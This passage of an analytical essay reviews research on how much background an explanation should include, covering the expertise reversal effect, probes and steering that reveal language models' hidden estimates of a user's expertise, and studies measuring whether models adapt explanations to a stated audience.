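A larger difference is that c(u) stands for the speaker's effort. People in conversation keep explanations short partly because talking takes effort. A chat assistant can produce another 300 words with almost none, so the calculation has to include the reader's effort explicitly, or nothing will limit the length.

L can be defined using *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which ties the value of an explanation to what the listener can do with it. The speaker answers a "why?" question, and the listener updates their beliefs, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action and the true state of the world. A cooperative speaker picks the answer with the highest expected reward. On this view, L is the reward a reader forgoes by acting without the missing item. A patient deciding whether to take leftover antibiotics for a cold loses a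 lot if the answer omits that colds are viral, but nothing if it omits the 50S subunit.

*Bayesian teaching*, which Patrick Shafto and colleagues developed, applies similar reasoning to examples. The teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right hypothesis, given what the learner already believes. Suppose a learner is torn between "antibiotics work on all germs" and "antibiotics work only on bacteria". Learning that penicillin does nothing for flu would help more than learning that it cures strep throat, because the flu example rules out the first hypothesis while the strep example fits both. A learner who already holds the second belief needs neither example. A teacher who misjudges the learner's prior beliefs will therefore choose the wrong examples, however well they know the subject.

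### What surplus detail costs

Educational psychologists have evidence that c is not close to zero. If it were, the threshold would be close to 1 and a writer could safely explain everything. The evidence is the *expertise reversal effect*, in which a teaching method that helps novices stops helping, or does harm, as learners gain knowledge. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews more than twenty studies of it.

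In a 1998 experiment by Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams, either alone or with embedded explanatory text. At first, the trainees learned far more with the text. After intensive training, those who had the diagrams alone did better on the tests and rated the material as easier to follow. A later experiment with narrated explanations of engineering diagrams had similar results.

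Studies by Alexander Yeung and colleagues compared putting definitions of unfamiliar words directly above each word with putting them in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary.

The table gives Kalyuga's effect sizes, which are differences between average scores, in standard deviations. A positive number means the fuller or more closely integrated format led to higher average scores. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the novices' gain as L and the experts' loss as c.

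| Comparison | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text or alone, troubleshooting test | 1.67 | −0.44 | 0.79 |
| The same, fault-finding test | 1.89 | −0.88 | 0.68 |
| Animated diagram with narration or alone | 1.18 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Definitions above words or in a glossary (1998) | 0.30 | −0.53 | 0.36 |
| The same, later replication (1999) | 1.08 | −0.79 | 0.58 |

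All five thresholds are below 0.91, so a ten-to-one ratio between L and c may favour background detail too much. I would not rely on the exact values, because the wiring study's figures come from groups of only 17 and 30 people, and a standard deviation among novices may not mean the same as one among experts. The glossary rows also concern where to put a definition, not whether to give one. These learners were studying for a test, whereas someone who gives up on an assistant's answer may lose more than a test score shows.

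Kalyuga argues that the reversal happens because people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. An explanation organises the material for novices, but experts have already organised it in memory and must spend effort matching the text against what they already know.

Danielle McNamara and colleagues had a different explanation for a similar result. In 1996 they found that added explanations in a science text helped readers who knew little about the subject, while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparser version on questions that required inference or problem-solving. They argued that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers draw on what they know, and so understand it more deeply. Kalyuga notes that both groups did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text explicitly stated. Which version was better for knowledgeable readers therefore depended on what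 they needed to do afterwards.

Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, tested how added background affects what experts and novices remember of a text. They gave 108 students a quiz on *Star Trek* and compared the top third (experts) with the bottom third (novices). The students read synopses of episodes, some with added background: characters' full names and roles, past romances, and what a warp drive is. The additions lengthened the average synopsis from 350 words to 384. The students then saw sentences that were identical in both versions. Experts vividly remembered reading 90% of them after the plain version but only 61% after the version with background. For novices the figures were 54% and 53%. A second experiment, with 240 students and a different measure of recollection, found a smaller drop for experts, from 69% to 56%, and again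 no reliable effect on novices.

So the background made the stories less memorable for experts and did not measurably help novices. If L is zero, the rule is to leave an item out however few readers know it. But anyone can follow these stories of war, romance and murder without knowing what a Betazoid is, and remembering a story vividly is not the same as understanding it. The plain version also called one character "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these were the same man. Experts may have remembered that version better because they had to make such connections themselves, as McNamara's account predicts, and not because the 34 extra words in the other version burdened them.

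The pattern does not always appear. Long and colleagues point out that McNamara's own results were mixed: sometimes the fuller text made no difference to deeper understanding, sometimes it affected only the knowledgeable readers, and sometimes it helped one group and hurt the other. A much larger study that McNamara co-authored, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), did not find the effect. In it, 511 high-school students took a reading assessment on either ecosystems or women's suffrage, with texts edited to make the links between sentences more or less explicit. Average scores on the two versions were 46% and 45% for ecosystems and 34% each for suffrage, and the effect of the editing did not depend on what students already knew. This counts against a general claim that clearer text harms experts. It counts less against the claim that surplus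 background harms them, since the editing added connecting words and repeated terms, not definitions and facts.

There is less evidence on surplus content than the number of expertise reversal studies suggests, because many of them compare other things, such as worked examples with unaided problem-solving. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a 2023 review, concludes that repeating content hinders learners with high prior knowledge, but found only four relevant studies. Some studies may also have missed a reversal because of how they grouped learners. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* criticises studies that split a class at its median score and call the halves novices and experts, because everyone in the class may know about the same amount.

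### Partial knowledge and linked items

The inclusion rule treats knowledge as all or nothing, but a reader may half-remember what peptidoglycan is. A writer can also give a brief reminder instead of omitting the item or explaining it fully. An expert barely notices "peptidoglycan, the mesh that forms the wall", and it gives a novice most of what they need. Suppose the reminder carries a loss of 0.3 for an informed reader and 3 for an uninformed one, while a full explanation carries losses of 1 and 0. At a p of 0.9, the average loss is 1.0 for omitting the item, 0.9 for the full explanation and 0.57 for the reminder. The reminder is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.81 and 0.96, a range in which a writer is likely to be unsure.

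Losses may not add up across items, either. The ten-item example assumed that a reader who lacks all ten items loses ten times as much as a reader who lacks one. In a tightly connected argument, a single missing step can ruin the whole answer, and further gaps then make no difference. If the whole answer is worth 10 to a reader, omitting all ten items means that the 10% of readers who are novices lose 10 each, an average loss of 1 across all readers. Including all ten still gives an average loss of 9. Including nine is worse than either, at 9.1, because the experts have to read nine things they know and the novices still can't follow the answer.

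The rule also ignores the effort of taking in each item, even for a reader who needs it. On Kalyuga's account of working memory, ten new ideas at once can overwhelm a beginner. The better answer for such a reader may make a smaller point that needs only three of them. The child's version of the antibiotics answer does this by leaving out peptidoglycan instead of defining it.

### Layered answers

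Experts can sometimes skip background they don't need, which would reduce c. In Kalyuga's account, the harm arises especially when they can't avoid processing it, as with text embedded in a diagram. A definition in the middle of a sentence is similarly hard to avoid, whereas experts can easily skip a separate paragraph headed "What is a cell wall?" because the heading shows what is in it.

A *layered answer* takes this further by giving a short version first and more detail on request. In the ten-item example, suppose a novice can get all the missing background by asking one follow-up question, with a loss of 3 for the effort and delay. If every novice asks, the average loss across all readers is 0.3, compared with 9 for including everything.

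Layering is weaker when novices don't ask for the background they need. Some will be embarrassed or in a hurry, and others won't know that they have missed anything, like the reader who takes "translation" to be about languages. If half the novices never ask and incur the full loss of 100, the average loss rises to 5.15. That is still lower than the 9 from including everything, but only because novices are rare in this example. If half of all readers were novices, the average loss from including everything would be 5, and layering would beat it only if no more than about 7% of novices failed to ask.

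Yeung's glossary was a layered answer on paper. Fifth-graders could look up every definition in it, yet they understood less than pupils who had the definitions in front of them. Kalyuga attributes this to the work of finding the word in the glossary, taking in its meaning and remembering it while finding their place again. A chat assistant could reduce that work by letting readers tap a word to see its definition, but they would still have to realise that they needed it.

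Another arrangement puts the background first. *Exploring the pretraining effect in learning classical Chinese reading skills* (2026) describes two earlier studies, on electrical engineering and on spreadsheets, in which teaching the components or key features beforehand helped inexperienced learners more than experienced ones. Novices who read definitions at the top of an answer don't need to notice a gap in their knowledge or ask about it. *Rethinking pre-training* (2025) warns that such an introduction may be redundant for experts, but they can easily skip a labelled block. Putting background first suits an audience with many novices, while the short answer with detail on request suits one made up mostly of experts.

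## How language models infer a reader's expertise

Whether one particular user should get the background first or the short answer depends on a guess about that user. Suppose an assistant receives these two messages from strangers:

> My son has been on antibiotics for three days and he's still got a fever. Is that normal?

> Pt on amox for CAP, still febrile at 72h. Atypical, or resistant pneumococcus?

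Both writers describe a patient who still has a fever after three days of antibiotics. The second writer abbreviates "patient", "amoxicillin" and "community-acquired pneumonia", and doesn't explain that atypical bacteria matter because amoxicillin doesn't work on them. The form of the question is also a cue. The parent asks whether something is normal, while the second writer has already narrowed the problem to two explanations.

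Other evidence comes from outside the current message. Earlier in the chat, the user may have said "I'm a GP" or asked a question that suggests how much they know. Some assistants keep notes from past conversations. The *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives the assistant it deploys, may also describe the users. Each of these can mislead. A parent can copy a line from a hospital letter, and a doctor worried about her own son may write like any other parent.

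### From cues to an answer

Early programs modelled their users with explicit rules. Elaine Rich's Grundy, from the late 1970s, recommended novels. Users described themselves in a few words, and Grundy matched the words to stereotypes, assumed the traits that went with them, and revised its assumptions if the user disliked a suggestion. In the 1980s David Chin's KNOME, part of a help system for the Unix operating system, sorted users into four levels from novice to expert and facts about Unix into four levels of difficulty. If a user asked about a simple command, KNOME inferred that they were probably a novice and so probably didn't know the harder ones. Cécile Paris's TAILOR described devices such as telephones. She noticed that adult encyclopedias list a device's parts while children's encyclopedias explain how it works, so TAILOR chose between these approaches based on which parts the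 user knew about, and could switch partway through a description.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using those of earlier tokens. Training favours keeping track of who is writing, because a clinical question full of abbreviations usually gets a different kind of reply than a parent's question does. By the time the model starts its answer, the activations may therefore contain an estimate of the writer's expertise, which affects the words the model is likely to use. The model has no table of expertise levels, and it need not put the estimate into words.

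Alternatively, a developer can have one model explicitly classify the user's expertise, then include the result in the instructions for the answer.

### Reading the estimate with a probe

Researchers look for hidden estimates with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input:

> p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

The x values are the activations at one layer, the θ values are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

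Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on a Llama 2 chatbot. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of each kind. The best education probe identified the correct one of three levels in 96% of 900 held-out conversations.

In a small independent project, a researcher had ChatGPT write 400 questions about Python problems, half as a novice and half as an expert, without stating the asker's experience. A probe at layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B classified the test questions as novice or expert with an accuracy of 0.883.

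Expertise is easier to infer from machine-written prompts than from real chats. A model told to write a novice's question produces a typical one, in which every cue suggests a novice, whereas real people give mixed cues. A probe can also learn the generator's habits, such as how long its "expert" questions tend to be. The Python probe confidently classified bare punctuation as expert-written, and it did poorly on chats with more than one message. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4 could not reliably tell a user's education unless it appeared explicitly in the text. Their probe may have found subtler evidence that GPT-4 missed, or it may have picked up traces of how the conversations were generated.

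Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on artificial cues transfer poorly. They trained probes on ordinary requests with an added explicit cue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar requests but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without added cues. Probes trained on conversations without added cues scored about 0.7 on the same kind of conversation. In those conversations, the probes were scored on how well they predicted the model's own inference about the user, which may be wrong.

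Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real users and reported 78% accuracy across age, gender and education after six turns. But all 19 had at least a college degree, and at least 17 were adults under 35. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have scored at least 82%, so the trial doesn't show that the probes can tell educated users from others.

### Readable is not the same as used

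An accurate probe shows that information about the user is present in the activations, but high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, in which they change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Chen and colleagues steered the chatbot by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the chatbot's activations in ten layers. For each of 30 questions, they produced one answer for a college-educated user and one for a user with little schooling, and GPT-4 correctly identified which was which 87% of the time. They then trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's own message. These probes were slightly less accurate at identifying the user's education level (93% against 96% for the first set), but when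 the researchers used them for steering, GPT-4 got every pair right.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested expertise directly. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations, as a high-school student, junior researcher, researcher or professor, without stating credentials. A probe was most accurate at identifying the partner's level at layer 8 of 80, where it scored 0.79, compared with 0.25 for guessing. By layer 40 it did little better than chance.

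The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between the two conversations' activations at a chosen layer. A score of 1 means this made the model's last layer look as it would have with the other speaker, and 0 means the last layer didn't change. The score was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe worked best. It was 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward.

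Adding the whole difference turns one set of activations into the other, including everything else that distinguishes the two conversations, so a late change is almost bound to affect the output. This makes the high scores less surprising. The failure at layer 8 is more informative. It may have happened because later layers can still use the partner's actual words, which the change left alone. Whatever the reason, editing the estimate where it was easiest to read would have had almost no effect.

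Steering is also imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues steered a Llama model to change its inference about one of the user's attributes, they succeeded 78% of the time, but on average 37% of its answers about the user's other attributes changed too.

### Adding the way people type

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) also used the way a user types, which a chat window doesn't normally pass on, as evidence of expertise. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business spent 25 minutes on a task in each field. They asked a chatbot 1,270 questions in total and, before sending each one, rated their own expertise on its topic from Novice (1) to Expert (5). The software recorded every key press and calculated, for each word, how long the user held the keys, the gaps between key presses, the typing speed and the number of backspaces. GPT-4.1 then estimated the user's expertise from the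 question, these figures, and ten of the user's other questions with their self-ratings.

The table gives the average distance, in levels, between the estimate and the user's own rating. The "always Novice" row is calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Text and typing (ExPerT) | 0.398 |
| Text only, with the ten rated examples | 0.488 |
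| Typing only, with the ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| Always "Novice" | 0.95 |
| Best earlier method | 1.162 |
| Random guessing | 1.600 |

Park and colleagues present this as a 65.7% reduction in error over the best earlier method. But that method ran on a 2023 model, Llama 2 7B, and did worse than labelling every user a novice. Most of the improvement came without the typing data, which lowered the error by only another 0.09. The ten rated examples probably matter a great deal, since GPT-4.1 was prompted to start from the user's usual level and normally move by no more than one. Examples from other users gave worse results. A user willing to rate ten questions could also rate the next one, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

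The reference labels were the students' ratings of their own expertise, not measurements of what they knew. If a student overrated herself and the system overrated her by the same amount, the measured error was zero. The self-ratings were still related to knowledge, since on a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who rated themselves Proficient or Expert in chemistry averaged 7.3 and self-rated Novices averaged 5.1.

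Satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot received the student's own rating of their level, rather than the estimate. Park and colleagues later had 16 of the students judge answers to 522 of their questions. Answers written without a level averaged 3.59, those using the student's rating 4.01, and those using the estimate 3.98, so the estimate kept nearly all of the benefit. Neither test included answers written for a deliberately wrong level, so part of the gain may come from the detailed writing instructions that accompanied the level.

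Typing data also raises privacy problems. People's typing rhythms differ enough to help identify them, and a raw log of key presses includes words the user deleted before sending. Slow typing can reflect fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. Park and colleagues acknowledge these risks and suggest processing the data on the user's device.

### Where the guesses go wrong

A short question may contain almost no evidence of the asker's expertise. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, questions from two academic tests and asked it five times per question to judge the asker's expertise. With a plain prompt, it answered "unknown" 28% of the time for one test and 83% for the other. Agreement between the five runs was low, at 41 and 31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. "Unknown" was a sensible answer because no real person had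 asked the questions, but the model often guessed anyway, and its guesses varied between runs.

Models often misjudge what people know, even with longer records to work from. *RecQuest* (2025) tested how well models estimate users' knowledge from conversations with a recommendation system. The most accurate model was right 52% of the time and heavily favoured the answer "Intermediate". In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had seven models estimate 27 people's knowledge of particular skills from years of workplace Slack messages. The estimates differed from the people's own ratings by an average of 21 to 33 points out of 100. Errors tended to be large for people who had written very little, but beyond a low minimum, more messages did not reliably reduce them. Many messages were acknowledgements or small talk, and people know things that they never mention at work.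 The method also involved sending the logs to outside AI providers, which many employers would forbid.

Language models can underrate experts who write casually. In a study by Park and colleagues, a self-rated expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 thought a novice was asking for an overview. Typing data corrected the mistake, because the expert had typed the technical terms without hesitating. This correction might fail for experts writing in a second language, who may type slowly and make grammatical mistakes.

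One person's expertise also varies by subject. Cao and Huang give the example of a computer science PhD student who asks about quantum computing without fully understanding the term. A stored note that this user is "highly technical" would lead a model to overestimate their knowledge of the subject even more. Some students in Park and colleagues' study even changed their self-ratings during a session, raising them as they learned and lowering them when they met something unfamiliar.

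### Stereotypes and default users

A model may also infer a user's demographic group from their tastes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small open-weight models on conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the topics were stereotypically associated with Asians, a probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. Yet when users asked the models about their own demographic group, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, so asking a model is a poor way to find out what it assumes about a user.

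Even after users had stated their gender, stereotyped topics could make the probe on Llama 3.1 predict the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The exact percentages are doubtful because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on explicit introductions, and Holmov and colleagues found that this kind of training transfers poorly. But some of the models' answers changed as well. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

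A language model's assumptions about who someone is can affect how much it tells them. Three of Chen and colleagues' participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male, though these experiments didn't measure expertise.

A model has to choose a level for its answer even when it has no good evidence of what the reader knows. Holmov and colleagues found that three models' activations represented the average user as a middle-income European man. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, the probes on two models shifted towards classifying the user as a child. By contrast, Shramay Palta and colleagues found that replies from Microsoft's Copilot, a deployed assistant, often assume more expertise than the user shows.

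### When the system prompt describes someone else

A system prompt can determine how a model judges the user's expertise before the user writes anything, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. An exploratory test used automatically generated conversations in which the system prompt described one kind of user and the messages suggested another. In one, the prompt told DeepSeek v4 Pro that it was helping a young child, but the user discussed investments, his wife and her maternity leave. The model wrote in its reasoning that these were adult matters, but it kept explaining them in a child's terms. In another, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist. This time the model wrote in its reasoning that the messages didn't match the description, and it changed the level of its explanations.

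DeepSeek adapted more readily to a mismatch in skill than to one in age or command of English. This may be because users in the skill conversations tended to ask outright for simpler or more advanced material, in which case the model was just doing what they asked. The test also included only seven completed conversations for DeepSeek, and the models that generated and scored the conversations often confused hints with explicit requests.

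Developers have reasons to want a model to follow the system prompt's description of its users, and also to want it to adapt to what a user's message suggests. An assistant on a children's website should keep its language simple even if one message sounds grown-up, because the next user may be seven. But if a hospital's system prompt describes all users as clinicians, and a patient's mother gets access and wants to know whether her son's fever is normal, a model that follows the prompt gives her an answer about resistant pneumococcus.

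## Whether models adjust an explanation to a stated audience

When a prompt correctly describes the reader, the model doesn't have to infer who the reader is. It still has to estimate what such readers know and write accordingly, so an answer that doesn't suit them suggests a fault in the writing step.

Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adjust explanations to a stated audience in *ELI-WHY*, using 13,392 "why" questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" GPT-4 wrote about 30,000 candidate questions, and the researchers removed duplicates and those too specialised for laypeople. Four language models then answered each question for a reader with an elementary-school education, one with a high-school education and one with a PhD in the subject. The prompts ruled out greetings and ornamental words so that the models would adapt the content and not just the tone.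 People judged only the answers from GPT-4, in a 2023 version.

Raters acting as educators read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and chose the level each answer suited, without knowing the intended level. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The raters placed most of the answers at high-school level, including one about blood types for elementary-school readers, which introduced antigens, and one about sweating for PhDs, which one rater found too thin for graduates.

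For 40 questions, raters also judged answers that the researchers had picked from the web, and 79% of these matched their intended level. The elementary answers came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, the high-school ones from blogs and pages for general readers, and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. Two researchers searched separately and then agreed on the best finds. GPT-4 had one attempt at each answer, while the web answers had been selected for fit, so the 29-point gap overstates how much better people are at writing for an audience. The raters also disagreed with the intended level of a fifth of these hand-picked answers, which suggests that even a perfect writer would score well below 100% on this test.

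Some of the mismatches may stem more from the question than from the answer. When raters found an answer simpler than GPT-4 had intended, the question tended to resemble those on the Reddit forum. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 defaults to a simple style for questions that people usually answer simply. But raters may also have judged the topic, in which case an answer about why the sun rises in the east may look elementary however the model writes it. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) sorted the reasons raters gave for their judgements of 90 of the answers. Wording was the most common reason, but for the two higher levels raters often cited when students learn the topic at school.

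In a second study, adults with different amounts of schooling read answers to 40 questions as learners. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to them and that they could connect to something they already knew. The web answers were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. The researchers used only GPT-4 answers that the earlier raters had placed at the intended level, so a typical GPT-4 answer might have done worse.

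Physics graduates found an informative GPT-4 answer at their own level for only 19% of the questions. The figure is low partly because the test required an answer to contain a concept new to the reader, but used questions that laypeople could answer. One psychology graduate rejected a detailed answer about why people sleep because years of reading studies had made it all familiar. That answer may have been at the right level for someone who didn't already know its content.

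### What readability formulas measure

Raters could not read 40,000 answers, so Joshi and colleagues scored the full set with formulas. The best-known readability formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which dates from a 1975 study of US Navy personnel and estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here are two sentences about penicillin:

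> The drug damages the wall, so the cell bursts.
>
> Bacteria contain water under pressure, so a bacterium with a damaged wall bursts.

The first sentence has nine words and nine syllables, so its grade is −0.3, below first grade. The second has 14 words and 25 syllables, so its grade is 10.9. Longer passages give less extreme grades than single sentences. But a child who doesn't know that water presses outwards on the wall will find the first sentence baffling, since a garden doesn't burst when someone damages its wall. The second sentence supplies the missing fact, but the extra syllables raise its grade.

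Joshi and colleagues used Flesch reading ease, which combines the same two ratios but is higher for easier text. They also measured the share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English, and had a model classify each answer's type of reasoning. A *mechanistic* answer describes how something happens (pollen comes loose because the tips of the anthers dry out), while a *teleological* one gives its purpose (pollen comes loose so that the plant can reproduce). Young children often favour teleological explanations. The table shows GPT-4's averages.

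| Measure | Elementary school | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per answer | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Uncommon words | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Mechanistic answers | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Every measure changed in the expected direction, but length changed the most. The elementary answers had an average reading-ease score that the usual conversion table places at grades 10 to 12. Scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, which Joshi and colleagues take as evidence that the versions were not meaningfully different.

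The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores depend on the subject as well as the audience. GPT-4's high-school answers on science and technology averaged 53, which is easier than the average of 48 for its elementary answers on other subjects. An answer about why countries have governments needs the word "government" at any level. Pooled scores could therefore overlap even if every elementary answer were simpler than the high-school answer to the same question.

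Estimated reading time, which is the number of characters multiplied by a constant, tracked the raters' judgements best of all these measures. Belem and colleagues found a much weaker link with length in the web answers, where word count correlated with the perceived level at only 0.15, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4's answers. Reading ease correlated more strongly for the web answers, at 0.58 compared with 0.35 for GPT-4's (ignoring the sign). People who write for children apparently differ from people who write for specialists more in their words and sentences than in how much they write, whereas GPT-4 signalled a higher level largely by writing more.

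Readability formulas can also rank texts in nearly the opposite order from readers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, and the Flesch–Kincaid grade correlated with the ratings at only 0.16. In other collections, the formula put a children's article about wind power at college-graduate level, probably because of words like "electricity", and a medical abstract full of abbreviations such as "GCDC" at tenth grade. Llama 3.3 70B was asked to judge how much background each text required, and it gave the children's article 4 out of 5 for reading ease and the abstract 1. Its ratings of the 60 summaries correlated with people's at 0.56, higher than any formula's, but this still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

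Researchers still use readability formulas because they take very little computation. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses two of them to test whether models write more complex language for users they treat as experts. *Classroom AI* (2026) requests explanations for six school levels, with limits as low as four words per sentence, and then sorts the results into grades using a combination of readability metrics. Such a method could easily rate "The drug spoils the wall, so the cell bursts" as first-grade text because it is short and uses short words, even though readers need to know what a cell wall is to understand it.

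### Missing concepts

The same problem appears in a full explanation that GPT-4 wrote for high-school readers about why the human brain folds. The reason given was that folding increases the brain's surface area and makes room for more neurons, like squeezing more circuits into a smaller computer chip. Most raters placed the explanation at graduate level. It used the technical terms "sulci" and "gyri", but one rater's main complaint was that it never explained why more surface would mean more processing. The only help was the chip comparison, which required some knowledge of electronics. Replacing "sulci and gyri" with "wrinkles" would have improved the readability score without explaining the link between surface and processing.

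To detect such gaps, a tester needs a record of which ideas depend on which. *SHAPE* (2026) represents a subject as a graph with arrows from each concept to those that require it. Each question requires a set of concepts, made up of its target concepts and everything they depend on. The student's missing concepts are the ones in this set that they haven't mastered. For the penicillin question, the set might contain cells, the bacterial wall and the pressure inside a bacterium. If a child has mastered only the first two, a tester can check whether an answer supplies the third.

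Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, built a graph of 85 concepts for an introductory Python course. They wrote 30 student questions and gave each one to ChatGPT (listed as GPT-4.5), Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, along with what the student already knew and was currently learning. One of their scores measures how often a prerequisite appears before the concept that depends on it, counting only pairs where the answer mentions both. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.61, so they mentioned the more advanced concept first in 39% to 50% of those pairs.

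The violation score makes the problem sound worse than it is, because the scoring program looks for keywords and compares where they first appear. If a student who understands loops asks about list comprehensions, a compact Python notation for building lists, a good answer might begin "A list comprehension is a short way to write a loop". The program would count that as a violation, although the student already knows enough to follow it. The score therefore can't distinguish a missing concept from a familiar one that comes up late.

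In a further experiment, Barlog and colleagues returned 62 weak answers to the models with their scores and a list of improvements to make. The models added the features that the feedback named, and the score for teaching support, such as worked examples and questions to check understanding, rose from 0.07 to 0.35 out of 1. But they did not get better at introducing concepts in order, and the score for this fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.55.

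### Letting readers choose the level

An assistant can write several versions of an answer for different audiences and let the reader switch between them. Like the layered answers discussed earlier, this lets the reader adjust the explanation if the assistant misjudges what they know. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, most of them researchers in science and technology, a chat window with a slider beside each answer. The slider's five positions showed versions that GPT-5 mini had written for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Participants used the slider to explore scientific topics they knew little about, and also tried an ordinary chat window.

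Thirteen of the 16 participants liked the flexibility. In the ordinary chat, seven typed out the level they wanted. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. But ten said the levels should differ more, and some could barely tell level 1 from 2, or 4 from 5.

To test how well models separate the levels, Panigrahi and August had five model configurations use reports by experts to write all five versions of answers to 98 scientific questions. They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words, information as the number of separate facts GPT-4.1 found, and length in characters. They then repeated the test with readers whose expertise differed more, this time for a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four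 steps between levels.

| Model | Jargon, college student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Facts, child to expert | Length, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% | 36% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% | 46% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46% | 80% | 41% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% | 37% | 98% |

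GPT-5.1's 51% for facts is well above chance, although Panigrahi and August describe it as close to chance. Five versions in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 tries. The test is also strict, because one small miscount of facts at any step makes the sequence fail. All the models did far better than chance on the child-to-expert versions, though they were much more reliable at making answers longer than at making them more technical.

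Most failures occurred between the more expert audiences. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a teenager than for a child on every question, but more for an expert than for a graduate student on only 37% of questions. Some of these failures may not matter to readers, since a graduate student and an expert in the same field share most of its vocabulary. Measuring jargon with a list of 3,000 everyday words also doesn't separate fairly technical terms from very technical ones.

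In other failures, models put background at the wrong level. In one pair of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the level 3 version used the term "meta-reason" without explaining it, while the level 4 version explained it in plain language. The explanation made level 4 longer but less technical. A reader who found level 4 too hard would move the slider down and lose the explanation they needed.

### Explanations of code

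Programmers differ widely in what they know, but early models did little to adjust their explanations accordingly. *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, from 2023, found that explanations of introductory Java and Python programs varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, but that their readability stayed at around seventh to eighth grade. Readability formulas don't measure how much background a text assumes, so this result doesn't show whether the models were adding or removing background.

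More recent work has mostly studied how people approach problems, not how much they know. In *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles*, Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3 70B to explain COBOL programs to people with particular styles, such as preferring to follow a process or learning by tinkering. They chose COBOL because none of their 53 software engineers had used it, so differences in prior knowledge would matter little. The engineers benefited more often when the explanation matched their style, but some mismatched explanations helped just as much.

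The follow-up, *Can LLM Code Explanations Adapt to Diverse Problem-Solvers' Needs?* (2026), examined the explanations themselves. Anderson and colleagues generated 1,072 explanations with six open-weight models and identified 13 kinds of linguistic change that the models made when prompts described readers with different problem-solving styles. Some models made these changes more often than others. But a reader who likes to tinker may be a beginner or may have written compilers for 20 years, and the results don't show whether a model would define a pointer only for the beginner.

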